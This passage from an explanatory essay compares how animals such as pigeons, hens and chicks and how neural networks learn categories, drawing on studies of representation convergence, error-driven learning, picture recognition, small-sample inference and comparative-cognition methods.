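Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores. When they used shuffled items to correct for chance similarity, most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were neighbors. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) also compared the shortest set of links that connects all the items.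 More capable networks agreed more on these links too, but much less on the distances.

This matters for generalization because the exemplar formula depends on distances. Suppose the stored example closest to a new item belongs to category A and the next two belong to category B. If the distances are 1, 3 and 3, the formula (with c = 1) gives A a probability of 0.79. If they are 1, 1.2 and 1.2, the probability is 0.38. Two learners can therefore rank an item's neighbors in the same order but put the item in different categories.

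Similar structure also doesn't guarantee similar meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers need a further criterion for what a representation stands for, perhaps based on how the system uses it in a task. For example, an internal state that is active for every bird in training could stand for birds or for anything that flies.

### Do animals and networks learn from error in the same way?

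The argument from error holds even if animals and AI systems don't share senses or concepts. Error-driven learning accounts for both blocking in pigeons and gradient starvation in networks, and it helps explain why the maze agents kept pursuing parts of their first goal.

One objection is that networks usually learn by backpropagation, which sends the output error back through every layer, whereas brains probably have no such overall error signal. Pandey, Lee and colleagues therefore tested a network whose sections each learned from their own local error (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, 2024). After training on images from a simulated chick chamber, the network recognized an object from new angles about as well as real chicks did.

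So learning is possible without an overall error signal, although this doesn't show that chicks learn as the network did. In any case, the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes behavior and is compatible with many brain mechanisms. It predicts the kind of mistake a deep network will make better than the size of that mistake, because deep networks favor easy features more strongly than the rule implies.

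### Do animals see pictures as things?

Pigeons that sort photographs of people may not realize that the photographs show people. Nasrini and Hampton (2024), in *No evidence of real-world equivalence in chickens*, tested whether four free-range hens connected pictures with the real things they showed. The hens learned to peck one of four symbols on a touchscreen for pictures of objects, predators, food and harmless vertebrates. The researchers chose the categories by how a chicken should react to the real thing, so "food" included both worms and sunflower seeds. The hens took an average of about 29,000 trials to learn the first 80 pictures.

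| New pictures | Hens' answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of objects, predators and food | Mostly correct |
| New kinds of predators, such as skunks and cats | "Predator" |
| New kinds of harmless vertebrates, such as herons and sheep | Most often "predator" |
| New kinds of food and objects | No better than chance |
| Vertebrates the hens had never met, such as elephants and penguins | "Predator" in three of four hens |
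| Fractals (computer-generated abstract patterns) | "Food" in all four hens |

Hens that recognized what the pictures showed should have answered at random for the fractals. Nasrini and Hampton concluded that the birds had probably sorted all the pictures by appearance. The fractals may have shared fine detail with pictures of cracked corn. The "predator" answers are harder to interpret, because it would be sensible for a chicken to treat every unfamiliar animal as dangerous.

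Screens may also look strange to birds. Manufacturers design them for human eyes, which have three types of color receptor, while birds have four and can see ultraviolet. A flat picture also lacks depth and doesn't show an object's true size. But Nasrini and Hampton cite studies in which pigeons transferred what they had learned between real objects and high-resolution pictures. They also cite one in which moving shapes on a video screen made roosters give the appropriate alarm call. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether an animal connects a picture with the real thing.

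The objection is serious for the claim that a pigeon has the concept "person". It matters less for comparisons with image classifiers, which also learn from pictures without ever encountering the objects or people in them. The hens' responses to the fractals show that a learner can sort familiar kinds of pictures well without having learned the intended category.

### What had the animals already learned?

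An adult pigeon has years of visual experience and a visual system that evolved over millions of years, while a new network starts with random weights. If the two prefer different features, the cause could be how they learn or what they have already seen. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that researchers can't fully control what pigeons, rats or monkeys see from birth, because the young need a parent. Chicks can grow up alone from hatching, so researchers can control what they see from the start.

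Pandey, Lee and colleagues used data from 35 chicks. In its first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60° on a screen. In the second week, the chick could approach either this object or an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. The chicks usually stayed near the object they knew.

The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks only on images from inside it, without labels. To test a network, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features to tell the two objects apart. Five learning methods scored between 69% and 83% on viewpoints the classifier had not seen. Unlike the chicks, the classifier learned from labels, but the networks stayed above chance even when the labels covered only one range of viewpoints.

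The networks' design contributed too. Untrained convolutional networks scored 60% with ten layers and 76% with 34, so a network's design can give it a helpful bias even when its weights are random. With training, a ten-layer network reached 89%. Networks that learned from the order of the images, as animals may do, also tended to do worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Nearly all of these networks matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical chick did.

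The match was worse when machines had to choose their own actions. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), virtual agents had to learn both to recognize an object and to move toward it. Most of the chicks learned to recognize the object from new viewpoints, but the agents developed only rudimentary recognition, and agents with identical designs behaved very differently.

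Waves of spontaneous activity spread across a chick's retina before it hatches, so even a newly hatched chick's visual system has had some experience. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained vision transformers on simulated retinal waves. Before training, the networks grouped unfamiliar objects by color. Afterwards, their later layers grouped the objects by shape, although the training included no objects. Some differences in which features animals and networks rely on may therefore come from early experience that most networks lack.

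Counting experience properly also changes comparisons of how much data learners need. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* argues that the usual complaint that networks need too much data reflects a biased comparison. Pandey, Lee and colleagues roughly estimate that a chick takes in about three million images in its first week, counting one image per tenth of a second and assuming the chick sleeps half the time. They trained their networks on at most 80,000 images.

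### How much can a few animals show?

Many of the experiments used between three and eight animals. If all n animals in an experiment show an effect, and they are a random sample of their species, the lowest share of the species consistent with that result at the usual 95% level is 0.05^(1/n). This is 37% for three animals, 47% for four and 69% for eight, so an effect in all four hens doesn't show that most hens would behave the same way.

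Even when a study has only a few animals, each one usually completes hundreds or thousands of trials, so the evidence about that individual can be very strong. Such a study can show that something is possible, such as a learner passing a test with new examples by using the wrong feature, but it has too few animals to estimate how often that happens. Experiments on AI have the same weakness when researchers train a network with only one random seed.

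### Can learners give the same answers for different reasons?

A simple associative model reproduced much of what pigeons did with striped discs, but similar behavior doesn't prove that two learners work alike. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that models very unlike human cognition can still reproduce people's behavior extremely well and partly match their brain activity. It recommends testing models under human-like limits, such as a small memory and learning from one experience at a time.

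A model and an animal that have agreed on every test so far may still disagree on the next one, especially if it is out-of-distribution, just as two rules that fit the same training pictures may classify a new picture differently. Their agreement is therefore most informative when it includes unusual mistakes that other plausible models would not make.

The choice of test can also affect how similar two learners seem. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network trained with 20 random seeds. Each learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. Size, shape or surface pattern defined the category. In some conditions the paired objects lined up well, so the defining feature was easy to spot, and in others distracting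 differences or similarities hid it. The table gives the share of correct answers after one labeled pair.

| Defining feature | Children, easy to spot | Network, easy to spot | Children, hard to spot | Network, hard to spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |

Children would have appeared to learn much better than networks in a study that used only shape, and much worse in one that used only size. Averaged over all 18 conditions, the children scored 84% and the network 81%, so the overall score alone would have made them look nearly the same.

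The study was designed to be fair to both kinds of learner, but some differences remained. For pairs without labels, the network received information on whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the experimenter told the children only to look. The network also went through its training 200 times, whereas the children saw each pair for six seconds. But the children had years of experience with objects, and the network started with none.

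### Does language change the comparison?

Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of text, and no animal in these experiments did. Language gives a model access to concepts that are hard to show in an image, such as the belief in freedom of speech, an example from Huh and colleagues. Training on captions also makes a vision system more likely to learn the distinctions that people make in words. An animal's failure to learn a category is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on language will fail too.

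Language doesn't remove the ambiguity in training examples, however. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code already understood language well, and they still learned something much broader than "write insecure code". Language models also learn by reducing errors, so one feature can still keep them from learning about another. Language does change which features are easy for them to learn, and experiments on pigeons can't show which features those are.

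### Methods and conclusions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes comparative cognition as the study of the mechanisms behind animal behavior, including how those mechanisms evolved and develop. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue that the field's methods can help researchers avoid both overstating and understating what AI systems can do. An earlier version, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), recommends that researchers control for alternative explanations and account for the limits of the tested system.

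A researcher who suspects that a system has learned a concept should first list simpler rules that would produce the same answers, then build a test on which those rules and the concept would give different answers. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) recommends adversarial controls, studies of failures and tests under altered conditions. It also cites six principles, including guarding against seeing machines as human, checking that a test measures what it is meant to, and valuing negative results. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* illustrates such principles with case studies from psychology and AI.

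A fair test must also avoid irrelevant demands. A pigeon in a go/no-go task may hold back from pecking only because a picture is new. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that extra task demands can similarly hide what a language model can do, and that asking a model a question can give a different result from measuring the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

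These methods don't depend on any similarity between animals and machines. A cue-conflict test distinguishes between two rules whether the learner is a hen or a language model, because the rules predict different answers. Pseudocategories, tests without feedback and training with several random seeds don't depend on such a similarity either.

How much support a conclusion needs before it can be carried over from animals to AI depends on what it claims. One clear case is enough to show that a learner can perform perfectly in training, succeed with new examples and still use an unintended feature. There are such cases in both animals and neural networks. The prediction that a feature that is easy to learn, or learned early, will hinder learning about others also carries over reasonably well, because it follows from error-driven learning and experiments on networks support it.

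Specific findings from animals carry over poorly to AI. Which feature a learner relies on, how many examples it needs and which categories are too hard for it all depend on its senses, its past experience and the task. For example, the number of pictures pigeons needed before they fully transferred the concept "same" to new pictures varied so much between procedures that it can't be used to estimate how many examples a network would need. The animal experiments give developers good reason to test which concept a system's goal depends on, but they don't show how likely that concept is to be the intended one.
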